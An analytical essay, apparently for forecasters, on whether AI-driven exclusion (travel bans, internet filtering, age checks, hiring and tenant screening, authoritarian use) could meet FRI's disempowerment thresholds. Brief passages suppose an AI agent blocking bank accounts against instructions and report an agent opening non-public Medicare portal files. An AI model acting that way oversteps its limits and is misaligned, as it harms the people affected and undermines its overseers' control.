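The American threshold is about 120 times FRI's figure of 81,000. The real gap is larger, because the test counts residents and most people on the list are foreigners. Common Dreams reports that the list contained more than 47,000 people in August 2013, of whom 800 were Americans. If the proportion was the same in 2016, about 1,400 Americans were on the list, and the threshold was about 7,000 times that number. A 2019 copy that leaked in 2023 had around 1.5 million entries, many of them aliases or alternative spellings of the same people's names. Even 1.5 million separate residents would have been less than a sixth of the threshold.

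China's defaulter list covers about 0.6% of the population, a fifth of the 3% the test requires. Courts also impose other flight bans, which bring the true share closer to 3%, but it is not known how much closer. The bans last long enough to meet the test, which explicitly includes flight bans, so it doesn't matter that debtors can still take a slow train. The main obstacle to meeting the test is that courts decide who is banned.

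The health codes are hard to judge because of the duration requirement. Suppose an app gives every resident one two-week red code a year, spread evenly over the calendar. About 3.8% of the population is then confined on any given day, but nobody is confined for more than two weeks. FRI's phrase "for a period of at least 3 months" most naturally describes how long each person is restricted, so the answer would be no. A forecaster who applied the period to the system as a whole would say yes. China largely stopped using the codes in December 2022, but this ambiguity would matter again in another pandemic.

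Russia planned to draft 261,000 men in 2026, according to Moscow 24's *Москвичам рассказали о правилах и нововведениях осеннего призыва 2026 года* (2026). That is about 0.18% of the population, and the threshold is 17 times higher. Enlistment offices summon more men than they draft, but those who obey will often report within weeks, which ends their exit ban. Only men who stay away for three months count toward the threshold, since ThePrint confirms that the ban lasts until they report.

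A new mobilisation could change this, because the driving ban also applies to reservists. Russia's defence minister put the country's mobilisation reserve at almost 25 million people in 2022. If about one in five of them ignored a summons and lost the right to drive for three months, the ban would affect more than 3% of residents. The test refers to "revocation" of a licence, while the Russian penalty only restricts the right to use it, but the effect on a driver is nearly the same. This leaves open whether such state systems should count at all.

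Cancelling driving licences also makes the threshold easier to reach elsewhere than FRI's comparison with the No Fly List suggests. The United States has more than 230 million licensed drivers, and 3% of its residents is now about 10 million people. If AI systems took over the enforcement of unpaid fines and cancelled one licence in 23 for three months, they would meet the threshold even if they barred no one from flying.

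## Restricted internet access

FRI's internet test has the highest population threshold of the five tests, at more than 10% of a country's people, but it requires the smallest loss. Losing access to one lawful part or function of the internet for three months is enough.

Governments and companies restrict access in four main ways, and AI matters much more to some of them than to others.

| Form | How it works | Where a trained model helps |
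|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Operators switch off their networks in a region or country | Hardly anywhere, because an order is enough |
| Blocked sites | Operators refuse connections to addresses on a list | Finding pages to add to the list, and recognising disguised traffic |
| Throttled or allow-listed service | Operators slow chosen services down, or let only approved ones through | Recognising a service that hides its name |
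| Exclusion from accounts | A platform closes a person's account or refuses to open one | Estimating ages and choosing which accounts to close |

### Shutdowns

A government can usually shut down the internet simply by ordering the companies that run the networks to cut service. The Taliban government did this in Afghanistan in 2025. Schneier's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* describes how the blackout grounded flights, interrupted banking and cut emergency communications in places still recovering from a major earthquake. It affected almost every internet user in the country but lasted only about two days, and the government didn't need software to select who lost access.

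The digital rights group Access Now and its partners counted 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023 (*Rising repression meets global resistance*). The UN Human Rights Council condemned deliberate disruptions in 2016 (Internet Society, 2026), but the number of countries with shutdowns has since risen from 28 to 52.

The count includes blocks on single platforms as well as blackouts, and it doesn't measure how many people lost access. The Wire's *India, Asia Pacific and the surge of internet shutdowns in 2025* reports that 75 shutdowns in 33 countries continued into 2026, which is a more useful figure for FRI's test. Some of these probably lasted three months and affected more than a tenth of a population, but they still wouldn't meet the test if officials ordered them and operators simply obeyed.

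### Filters and approved lists

Blocking a site doesn't require much more intelligence than a shutdown. The operator's equipment compares the address a user requests with a list and refuses the connection if it finds a match. A trained model can help write the list by searching millions of pages for forbidden text or images. It can also help detect the use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide the sites a person visits by sending all her traffic through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere. The sizes and timing of the data packets can still reveal that she is using a VPN, and a classifier can learn these patterns.

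Simple rules can also do much of this work. Researchers who sent test connections through China's national firewall reported in 2023 that it detected some disguised traffic by counting the ones in its data. Computers store data in bytes of eight bits, each a one or a zero. Well-encrypted data looks random, so it averages about four ones per byte. The firewall used a fixed formula that treated a connection as suspicious if its first packet averaged between roughly 3.4 and 4.6 ones per byte and didn't look like readable text or ordinary web traffic. Trained models probably matter more inside China's social media companies, which have to remove forbidden posts themselves and use automated classifiers alongside human moderators.

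Throttling means slowing a service until it is barely usable. To do this, the operator has to pick out that service's traffic. The opening message of a connection often names the site in readable form, which a fixed rule can match. A classifier becomes useful for identifying the traffic when the service hides its name.

Access Now's *Breaking records, breaking connections* (2026) describes widespread mobile internet disruptions in Russia in 2025, tied to alleged drone threats and major political events. That September, the digital ministry introduced a list of services that should keep working on phones during the cuts. The list included state services, the search company Yandex, the social network VK, large online shops and the state-backed messenger Max.

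An approved list blocks every new site until somebody approves it, whereas an ordinary blocklist leaves new sites reachable until somebody bans them. An approved list is much worse for users but technically easier for the operator, which no longer has to recognise VPNs or anything else it wants to stop.

Ten per cent of Russia's population is about 14.6 million people, slightly more than the population of Moscow. A three-month mobile internet cut in Moscow and one other large city would therefore meet the thresholds for population and duration, though many people would still have a fixed connection at home. But it would be hard to hold AI systems responsible, because the operators would be following an order and a list.

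### Australia's age limit

AI plays its largest role when a platform must decide whom to exclude. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. The online safety regulator, eSafety, has focused on ten platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube.

Platforms can't rely only on the age a user enters. According to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), they should combine several checks until they are confident of the answer:

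- the age range associated with the user's device, which Apple's app store can supply
- a check against bank records, an identity document or a database of email addresses
- facial age estimation, in which a model guesses a person's age from her face
- age inference, in which a model looks for signs in an account's activity that its owner is a child

Facial age estimation works well for people much younger or older than the age limit of 16, but makes more mistakes for people close to it. Suppose its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 years (an invented figure) and each attempt is independent.

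| Person's age | Chance of passing as 16 or over on one attempt | Chance of passing at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 14½ | 16% | 58% |
| 15½ | 37% | 90% |
| 16½ | 63% | 99% |

The attempts are not independent, because the model assesses the same face each time, so repeated attempts help less than this. They still help protect 16-year-olds from wrongful exclusion, but they also let more younger children through. eSafety found that some platforms allowed ten or more attempts, when good practice was no more than five. At least one platform had invited users who gave an age under 16 to take a check in case they had entered the wrong age. These choices may help explain why eSafety saw no widespread problem of platforms blocking people who were old enough.

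#### Accounts and people

Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in Australia by mid-December 2025. Fewer people than that were affected, because many children had several accounts and some accounts were inactive. The country has only 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, according to Biometric Update's *Australian age assurance law prompts removal of 4.7M underage accounts*. Counting each account as a different person would therefore overstate the share of Australia's roughly 28 million people affected, putting it at about 17%, well above FRI's threshold.

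Surveys give a better idea of how many children were affected. In early 2026, eSafety surveyed 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 and found that the share whose child had at least one social media account had fallen from 49.7% to 31.3%. The regulator's main evaluation, which follows more than 4,000 children and families, found a smaller fall after three months, from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share of under-16s who used social media at all, including without an account, fell even less, from 85.9% to 81.5%.

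The table converts these percentages into numbers of people. It assumes that the evaluation's figures apply to children aged 10 to 15 and that there are equal numbers of children at each age.

| Group | Approximate number of people | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| FRI's threshold | 2.8 million | 10% |
| All children aged 8 to 15 | 2.5 million | 8.9% |
| Fall in children with an account, parents' survey | 460,000 | 1.6% |
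| Fall in children with an account, main evaluation | 190,000 | 0.7% |
| Fall in children using social media at all | 80,000 | 0.3% |

The parents' survey may overstate the fall, because the evaluation found that some parents had become less aware of what their children did online. But all three falls exclude children who, for example, lost TikTok but kept Instagram, and losing one platform is arguably enough for a test about "parts" of the internet. Even so, only about half of children aged 8 to 15 had any account before the law. If every child with an account had lost at least one, they would have made up about 4.4% of the population.

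Even perfect enforcement would fall short of the 10% threshold unless it also kept out about 300,000 other people, such as adults who refused an age check. A forecaster could reach the threshold by counting all of the about five million Australian children under 16, whom the law is meant to keep off these platforms. But that would include babies and toddlers, who haven't tried to use the platforms and been turned away by an age check.

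AI systems were responsible for only some of the lost accounts. When eSafety asked parents why their child no longer had an account, 43.6% said that the platform had deactivated it, 36.3% that the child had, and 26.6% that a parent had. (Parents could give more than one reason.) Some of the platforms' removals did not require AI, because if a child had entered her real date of birth, the platform could calculate her age from it.

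Two-thirds of parents whose children kept an account said the platform had not yet asked for an age check, so most of these children did not have to fool a model.

The numbers may rise. Meta removed over 500,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts before the law took effect and had removed more than 750,000 in total by the end of June (Meta, 2026). The communications minister said in October that she expected legal action against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube (The Straits Times, *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*). The government has doubled the maximum penalty to A$109.2 million. A platform that faces such a penalty for admitting children, but loses little by turning away a few adults, has the same incentive to exclude too many people as a bank that screens for criminals.

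### The dispute over age checks

Supporters of the law argue that children face serious dangers on social media and that parents can't deal with them alone. CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* reports that a criminal in his forties tricked a teenager, Mac Holdsworth, into sharing an intimate photo, demanded money, and then sent the photo to Mac's friends and family. Mac took his own life the following year, and his father now speaks in schools about the hazards of social media. Biometric Update's *Australia’s High Court weighs free speech challenge to social media age law* reports that when the court heard two challenges to the law in November 2026, government lawyers listed seven risks, including addictive use, lost sleep, depression and suicidal thoughts.

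Peter Malinauskas, the state premier who first proposed the restrictions, accepts that children will find ways around the ban but thinks they will use social media less than they would without a community standard. In eSafety's evaluation, the share of children who felt they were missing out by not having social media fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, which gives his view some support.

The online forum Reddit and a rights group, the Digital Freedom Project, each brought one of the two challenges. Both argue that the law interferes with political communication, which Australia's constitution implicitly protects. Noah Jones, a teenager who opposes the law, told reporters outside the court that it was a step towards censorship. His mother said she was "fiercely afraid" of what social media does to young people, but that a ban would leave them ignorant of how to use it safely (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's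 highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*).

The privacy objection also applies to adults, because a platform has to check or profile all its users to find the children among them. Michal Luria, Aliya Bhatia and danah boyd warn that stricter checks could force more people to hand over identity documents and push young users towards less moderated parts of the internet, according to Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban*. They would rather regulate addictive design and data collection. Children's daily use of messaging apps rose after the law took effect, which fits their concern about where young users would go.

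It is too early to say whether the law makes children safer. A study in *The BMJ* followed 408 people aged 12 to 17 and found that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. With so few children leaving the platforms, researchers could hardly expect a large effect on health. Stricter enforcement would test the policy more fairly, but it would also further reduce everyone's privacy.

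### Illegal at the time of restriction

FRI presumably excluded illegal parts of the internet so that filters against child abuse images or online fraud wouldn't count. The exclusion works well for material that is illegal for everybody but badly for the Australian law, which places the duty on the platform. Under that law, TikTok remains a lawful service and a 14-year-old with an account commits no offence.

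The better reading is that closed accounts count towards the 10%. The law requires platforms to prevent children from having these accounts, which could suggest that the accounts themselves are illegal. But eSafety says it can't prove a breach just by showing that some children still have accounts. It has to show that the platform lacked appropriate systems. A platform that takes every reasonable step and still misses a child has therefore obeyed the law, so it would be odd to call that child's account an illegal part of the internet.

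Strangely, this means that a restriction doesn't meet the test if the government criminalises the users first. Suppose another government makes it a crime for anyone to use foreign messaging apps, and the next morning an AI system cuts off the 30% of the population who use them. The test isn't met, because the apps were already illegal. It could be met if the law instead put a duty on companies and left users alone. Only the internet test has this exception. FRI's voting test, for example, doesn't exclude people whom the law bars from voting.

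The order of events can also matter. If an AI system blocks a service in January and parliament outlaws the service in February, it was legal when the restriction began but illegal for most of the three months. FRI's wording leaves it unclear which of these matters.

### Filters that were already there

AI systems meet the test in any year they restrict internet access, even if the restriction isn't new. On a broad reading, they met it before FRI wrote the question.

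Email spam filtering is the simplest example. Large providers have used machine learning to filter spam for years, in countries where far more than 10% of people use email, and the filters also catch lawful newsletters and sometimes personal messages. If receiving a lawful message is a "function" of the internet, spam filtering met the test long ago. Few people would call this disempowerment, especially as users can usually look in the spam folder.

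A narrower reading would count only people who want access and can't easily restore it. Spam filters would no longer count, but China's filtering still might. It has kept most of the country's more than one billion internet users off Google, Facebook and YouTube for over a decade. The duration and the number of people are far above what the test requires, so the answer depends on how many of those people want access and can't easily restore it.

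Neither is easy to judge from outside. Chinese law forbids broad categories of content and unauthorised ways around the firewall, but the government publishes no full list of blocked sites, so it is often unclear whether a blocked page is also illegal. Blocking the best-known foreign sites requires only a list of addresses. A yes would therefore have to rest on the lawful posts and pages that trained models remove or block, and these would have to count as a "part" of the internet. If they do, a forecaster who gives the internet test a low probability is predicting that something already happening will stop, which is a flaw in the question's design.

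## Refused housing and employment

Landlords and employers often receive more applications than they can read, and many use software for the initial screening. It is unclear whether the resulting refusals could meet FRI's fifth test. The test requires AI systems to be responsible for "legally restricting" the access of more than 5% of a country's citizens to housing or employment of a certain type or in a certain area, for at least a year.

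### From application to refusal

A landlord usually sends an applicant's details to a screening company, which searches credit files, eviction cases and criminal records for entries that seem to be hers. If the company matches only on name and birth date, it can report a stranger's conviction as hers, just as election offices can confuse two voters. A correct record can also mislead, for example if a former landlord filed to evict her and then dropped the case.

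Some companies turn these records into a score. According to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented tenants in a lawsuit against the screening company SafeRent, landlords could not adjust SafeRent's score. The score also ignored housing vouchers, through which public authorities pay landlords an average of more than 73% of the rent directly. A tenant with an average voucher would owe only about $540 of a $2,000 rent, so an old credit card debt is poor evidence that the landlord will go unpaid.

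SafeRent argued that it only supplied reports and that landlords made the final decision, according to Fortune (2024). The tenants' lawyers and the US Department of Justice replied that the algorithm still influenced who got housing, and the judge refused to dismiss those claims. SafeRent then settled for $2.275 million, and a federal court in Massachusetts approved the deal on 20 November 2024. For five years, SafeRent may not score applicants who hold vouchers or use a score to recommend accepting or declining them. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) adds that landlords who want a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher.

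One group covered by the SafeRent settlement was Black and Hispanic voucher holders who had been denied housing "because of their SafeRent Score", according to Cohen Milstein's *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024). A landlord's final say does not protect applicants if he simply follows a score he can't adjust. The settlement does not establish that the scores were discriminatory.

Hiring software can compare a CV with a job advertisement, or it can test applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vendor pymetrics had applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as trust, planning and appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier on the gameplay of at least 50 employees already in the role, and on random profiles for contrast. Applicants therefore did well if they played like existing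 staff, which may or may not mean they would be good at the job.

The classifier scored each application between 0 and 1, and pymetrics did not recommend those below 0.5, which made up 41.8% of applications on average. Bommasani and colleagues treat a failure to be recommended as a rejection, because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read. The number of applications is also the employers' best defence of the software, since without it a recruiter may read only the first hundred.

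### The same person, rejected everywhere

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out that few landlords or employers can afford to build such systems, so many buy them from the same vendors. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used algorithms from one hiring vendor, HireVue. Researchers call this reliance on shared vendors an algorithmic monoculture, and worry that it causes outcome homogenization, in which the same people get bad results everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls it a "systemic failure" when every company turns a person down.

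Some people will fail everywhere by bad luck, so researchers compare the observed rate with the rate they would expect if employers decided independently. If an applicant tries *k* employers, with rejection rates *f*₁ to *f*ₖ, her chance of failing everywhere by luck alone is

*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ

Bommasani and colleagues analyzed about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers through pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. If each application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, about one in 6,000 of these applicants would have been rejected every time, rather than one in 25. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because some positions reject far more people than others and some applicants may have chosen mostly those. When the researchers simulated people applying more widely, applicants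 needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

This is partly because 42 of the models screened applicants for more than one company. The same model gives the same answer when it receives the same data, and pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone for that long. But some people also failed every screening when different pymetrics models assessed them.

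Bommasani and colleagues also looked at an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. About as many applicants failed everywhere they applied as would be expected if the firms had decided independently. This makes it more likely that shared screening caused the pattern at pymetrics, although the applicants and jobs in the two studies were very different.

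These people were not necessarily shut out of work. In the simulation, each applicant would have been recommended by at least one pymetrics model if they had applied for every position. Most people in the data made only one application through pymetrics, and they could also apply to employers that didn't use it.

Racial disparities in rejections were larger for some positions than the overall averages suggest. American regulators may investigate a hiring process if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. The vendor, pymetrics, had tried to remove bias from each model it made. Across all applications, it recommended 52.5% of those from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But in about 11% of positions, the ratio for Black applicants was below four-fifths by a statistically significant margin, and these positions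 received 26% of Black applicants' applications.

### Does sharing a model exclude more people?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics have overstated the danger of firms sharing an algorithm. Suppose 100 people apply to 90 firms that will each hire one person. If every firm uses the same ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up, and so on until ten people are left without a job. Ten people are also left without a job if every firm uses a different ranking, although they may be different people. A shared algorithm excludes more people only if firms leave jobs empty rather than hire anyone below a fixed score, and Hedden and Raghavan see no evidence that this would raise unemployment much.

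This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture puts more people out of work at any one time. But FRI's test also depends on how long people are excluded, and a shared ranking can affect that a lot. Suppose all 90 jobs become vacant again every three months.

- With one shared ranking that never changes, the same ten people are out of work for the whole year.
- With fresh random rankings each time, everyone has a 10% chance of missing out in each round. The chance of missing out four times in a row is one in 10,000, so probably nobody is out of work for the whole year.

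The difference would be smaller in practice than with random rankings, because employers look for many of the same skills. A shared model could still replace many short spells out of work with long exclusion for a few people, without changing the unemployment rate.

Employers may have their own reasons to avoid a shared model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) found that sharing one can lower the average quality of decisions even when nothing unexpected happens. Hedden and Raghavan agree that several different algorithms together hold more information than a single equally good one, but note that a vendor could combine them into one. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) cites a theoretical model in which applicants do better on average under monoculture, though this doesn't help the person at the bottom of the shared ranking.

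### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies using Workday software, and that all of them rejected him. According to HR Dive, many rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that they were automated. He sued Workday in February 2023. He and the other plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

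In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to bring the age claim as a group. Workday had warned that the group could be enormous, but she wrote that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". More than 15,000 people have joined. She has also accepted that Workday could be liable as an "agent" if employers gave it their usual job of rejecting or advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

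In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the judge to let their other claims proceed as class actions too, which could cover millions of applicants. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the group suing over age discrimination. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

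The plaintiffs say that rejections of Black applicants differed from the expected number by more than 18 standard deviations, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Chance almost certainly didn't cause the gap, but the gap could still be small. With a million applications from each of two groups, rejection rates of 80% and 81% would differ by about 18 standard deviations.

Workday replies that it "made none of the decisions" and that its customers choose which features to switch on. It says that its tools look only at qualifications, that it tests them for bias, and that nothing shows they scored most of the 15,000. It also points out that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison would be strong evidence if it came from full hiring records, but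 most employers reject or ignore most applicants, with or without AI.

Applicants can rarely find out whether a company used AI to assess them. De Liban (2025) notes in *Austerity Intelligence* that most private companies don't have to disclose their use of AI. If Workday succeeds in breaking up the group suing it, the members could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). The plaintiffs say individual cases would be too expensive and complex to be realistic (Hoff, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*, 2026).

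California took a different approach in September 2026, when it banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. The ban doesn't help applicants who are never hired. Putting a person in charge also achieves little if that person applies the same bad rule as the machine, as Michigan's fraud cases showed.

### Official checks on the right to work

American employers can use E-Verify, a federal system that some states make compulsory, to check whether a new employee may work in the country. The system compares her details with Social Security and immigration records. If they don't match, she has a short time to contest the result. If she doesn't contest it or is unsuccessful, the system issues a final nonconfirmation and her employer can fire her.

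A government-commissioned evaluation published in 2012 estimated that about 0.3% of authorised workers initially got a mismatch by mistake, and that about 6% of final nonconfirmations went to people entitled to work. If the government ran the whole American labour force of about 170 million people through E-Verify and the 0.3% rate still held, about 510,000 authorised workers would get a false mismatch. That is far below FRI's threshold for the United States, which is about 16 million citizens.

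An official database can exclude people more thoroughly than any private vendor. A worker who loses a job because of a faulty record can expect to lose the next one too if that employer uses E-Verify, until somebody corrects the record. But E-Verify works by comparing records, which doesn't require a trained model, so it would be hard to call it an AI system.

### What "legally" means

FRI's point of comparison for this test is the US sex offender registry. Some states' laws forbid people on it to live near schools. That is a legal restriction in the ordinary sense, whereas a landlord who rejects an applicant for a low score is only declining to sign a contract.

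"Legally" can be read narrowly as "by force of law" or broadly as "lawfully", which would include any restriction the law permits. The table applies both readings, assuming that an AI system is responsible and that the restriction lasts a year.

| Restriction | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| The law bars people on a registry from living near schools | Counts | Counts |
| The law forbids employers to keep workers who fail an official check | Counts | Counts |
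| Landlords lawfully refuse people with low scores | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Landlords refuse people with low scores, in breach of discrimination law | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

The last row gives a strange result. If the plaintiffs in *Mobley* proved that Workday's software had illegally kept millions of people out of work, those people would no longer count on either reading. A forecaster could avoid this by ignoring the word "legally", but FRI presumably included it for a reason.

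The narrow reading fits the registry example better, and it would also cover the Russian draft register's suspension of property registration if that kept men from housing. But it excludes all private screening, however many people are affected. One vendor could keep a fifth of a country's citizens out of every large landlord's flats for ten years without meeting the test. CX's prompt mentioned a "blacklist", which private companies can also keep.

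The test might already be met on the broad reading. TechTonic Justice counts 39.8 million low-income Americans whose landlords use background screening systems, and at least 24.4 million low-wage workers whose employers use AI to hire, monitor or evaluate them. If everyone in the first group were a citizen, the test would be met if AI screening kept about 40% of them out of some type of housing for a year. Housing "of a certain type" could include flats owned by large companies, the landlords most likely to buy such software.

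Like the group's food stamp figure, these totals count everyone exposed to the systems, whether or not they were refused. A single refusal doesn't amount to a year's loss of access if the person finds a similar flat the following week. Neither landlords nor vendors publish the more relevant figure, which is how many people landlords keep refusing for a year because of the same scores.

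## Whether authoritarian use counts, and when AI is responsible

Suppose an AI system blocks the bank accounts of 100,000 people for a year in a country of ten million. That is enough for FRI's assets test, but it could have happened in several ways:

- A minister wants to punish people who gave money to the opposition, and the system finds and blocks them as she intended.
- The central bank wants to stop money launderers, and the system wrongly blocks innocent customers.
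- The central bank tells an AI agent to write to suspicious customers without touching their accounts, and the agent blocks the accounts anyway.

Exclusion can be deliberate, the result of error, or against instructions. Michigan's false fraud findings excluded people by error, while the red health codes that officials arranged for bank depositors in Zhengzhou were deliberate. There is no well-documented case of mass exclusion against instructions. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but this didn't keep anyone out of a service.

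A case can also change from an error into a deliberate policy. Robodebt may have begun as an error, but the Australian government kept it running for almost three years after heavy public criticism. It is hard to call a new demand for money sent in 2019 a simple mistake. A government can also present a deliberate exclusion as an error by blaming the software.

Forecasters disagree most about whether deliberate exclusion by a state counts. If a dictator uses AI to bar his critics from travelling, that may not be the kind of event FRI's interviewee had in mind.

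### What FRI's wording implies

The text mostly supports counting authoritarian use. FRI limited only the voting test to liberal democracies, though it could have limited the other four in the same way. Even the voting test has no restriction on government intent, so a liberal democracy that deliberately used AI to throw out 5% of its citizens' votes would meet it.

The figures FRI gave for scale also suggest that its question includes deliberate restrictions, since they cover restrictions that American governments impose on purpose. These governments keep people with felony convictions from voting, put suspects on the No Fly List and limit where registered sex offenders can live.

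The administrative disempowerment question also has no condition excluding deliberate harm, although FRI's writers included one in other questions. The question about a million deaths, which came from the same interviewee, requires a panel of experts to find that no human in nominal control of the AI systems intended the deaths. Another question, for 2040, counts only "accidental" damage, which McCaslin and colleagues define as damage that the groups who designed or deployed the systems did not intend.

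Its absence may be an oversight, however. One of FRI's prompts for 2050 describes harm from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. But the finished question covers any two sufficiently deadly or costly events that AI systems cause at least two years apart, with no condition about intent. Two deliberate attacks with AI-guided weapons might therefore qualify, although they have little to do with the prompt.

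The case against counting authoritarian use relies on CX's prompt, which described people locked out "by AI". If a minister chose the victims, it is more natural to say that the minister locked them out. In the next prompt, CX imagines humans losing control of military systems, which suggests that CX meant the lockout as an early sign of losing control. The Manifold title, which calls the event "AI-caused", also fits this reading.

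Under the published wording, deliberate exclusion counts as long as AI systems are responsible for it. CX's own examples were a blacklist and a watchlist, which authorities usually compile on purpose. Anyone resolving the question also has to apply the criteria rather than guess what the interviewee was thinking.

### Whether it should count

A woman who can't buy food because her account is blocked is no better off if the block was an accident. *Human empowerment in an AI society* takes a similarly broad view, treating people enforcing their will on others as one kind of disempowerment and humanity's loss of its ability to steer the future as another. A count of the people AI systems shut out of ordinary life could miss the largest cases if it excluded deliberate ones.

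Counting deliberate harm is also more practical, because otherwise somebody would have to establish what a government had intended, and a government that excludes people on purpose has every reason to call it a mistake.

The main objection to counting authoritarian use is that FRI was looking for early signs of extinction from AI. If a dictator successfully uses AI to ban his critics from flying, the system is doing what he wants. That is terrible for his critics, but if anything it is mild evidence that humans can control AI. A forecaster who sees only that the question resolved yes can't tell this case from one in which nobody could switch the system off.

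This objection is not decisive, because FRI's extinction question covers deaths of which AI is the direct or proximate cause, even if the AI remains under human control. According to McCaslin and colleagues, this includes events that would have been extremely unlikely "but for" AI's substantial involvement in the preceding year. Deaths from an extinction-level plague that a dictator used AI to design would probably count.

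FRI has treated misuse as a separate danger elsewhere. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were sceptical of existential risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. They asked both groups about several bad outcomes over the next thousand years, and distinguished extinction that AI causes intentionally, extinction that it causes unintentionally, and extinction through misuse.

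One participant, arguing for the concerned side, suggested that states might misuse AI systems "but then lose control of them". If a state had connected such a system to every bank account and border gate, the system would already have extensive power over people's money and travel. 80,000 Hours similarly thinks some of the dynamics that could let misaligned AI systems seize power could also let the humans controlling AI do so.

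Repression is therefore somewhat relevant to extinction, though probably less so than a system that its deployer can't stop. It makes sense to count deliberate exclusion but record separately how it came about.

### Officials who might refuse

Another argument for counting repression is that AI could make it more common. Rulers have always needed officials to carry out their orders, and officials sometimes refuse. In a comment on the online forum LessWrong, Bakalar agrees with a passage warning that whoever controls the models could command a bureaucracy that "will not leak, whistleblow, or disobey an illegal order".

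Officials who refuse to carry out restrictions do protect people. The election board in St. Louis declined to follow Missouri's instruction to block voters whom SAVE had flagged. Software with the same instruction would have blocked them. But officials often comply, and in Zhengzhou they turned the health codes red themselves.

Any large state can afford to pay the officials needed to ban millions of people from travelling. If each ban takes ten minutes to process, banning 3% of Russia's residents, or about 4.4 million people, would take roughly 730,000 hours of work, which 430 officials could do in a year.

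AI saves far more work when a ruler doesn't yet know whom to ban. Russia would need about three million officials to spend ten minutes a day reading each person's messages. A language model could do much of that reading, and almost nobody would have to agree to the surveillance.

When the ruler already knows whom to exclude, a fixed rule can remove an official's discretion as well as AI can. Russia's draft register, for example, generates restrictions for a commissar to sign, and this doesn't require a trained model. The argument about refusals is therefore a good reason to worry about automation in general, and about AI mainly where a person would otherwise have to read, interpret or predict.

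Some kinds of repression also still need people to carry them out. Iran installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who weren't wearing the hijab, but women kept defying the dress code, according to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026). The cameras didn't prevent an enormous uprising in January 2026 either. The government survived by having its forces fire on protesters, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. But blocking a bank account requires much less of the people involved than shooting into a crowd, so the chance that they will refuse is probably a weaker protection against administrative exclusion.

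### When AI fails an autocrat

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI can't give rulers the precise control they hope for. A system that predicts who is dangerous needs a cut-off. A low cut-off flags many innocent people and angers them, while a high one misses real opponents. They call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma", and think better software can't remove it because active opponents are so rare. In their example, ten people in a million are real threats, so even a 99% accurate system flags about 10,000 innocent people.

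The table shows the dilemma for an imaginary country of 50 million people with 500 dissidents, the same proportion as in their example. It assumes that scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and that the average dissident scores three standard deviations above the average innocent person.

| Cut-off, in standard deviations above the average innocent person | Dissidents caught, out of 500 | Innocent people flagged | Share of the population |
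|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 250 | 67,000 | 0.13% |
| 2 | 421 | 1.1 million | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 467 | 3.3 million | 6.7% |

Lowering the cut-off from 2 to 1.5 catches 46 more dissidents and flags another 2.2 million innocent people.

This works against the ruler, but it makes a yes to the FRI question more likely. If the system cut everyone it flagged off from their money for a year, a cut-off of 2 would be low enough to meet the assets test. If it also banned them from travelling for three months, a cut-off of 1.5 would be low enough to meet the movement test as well. A perfectly accurate system would affect only 500 people and meet neither test. The ruler meant to exclude 500 people and excluded millions, so the case is both deliberate and an error.

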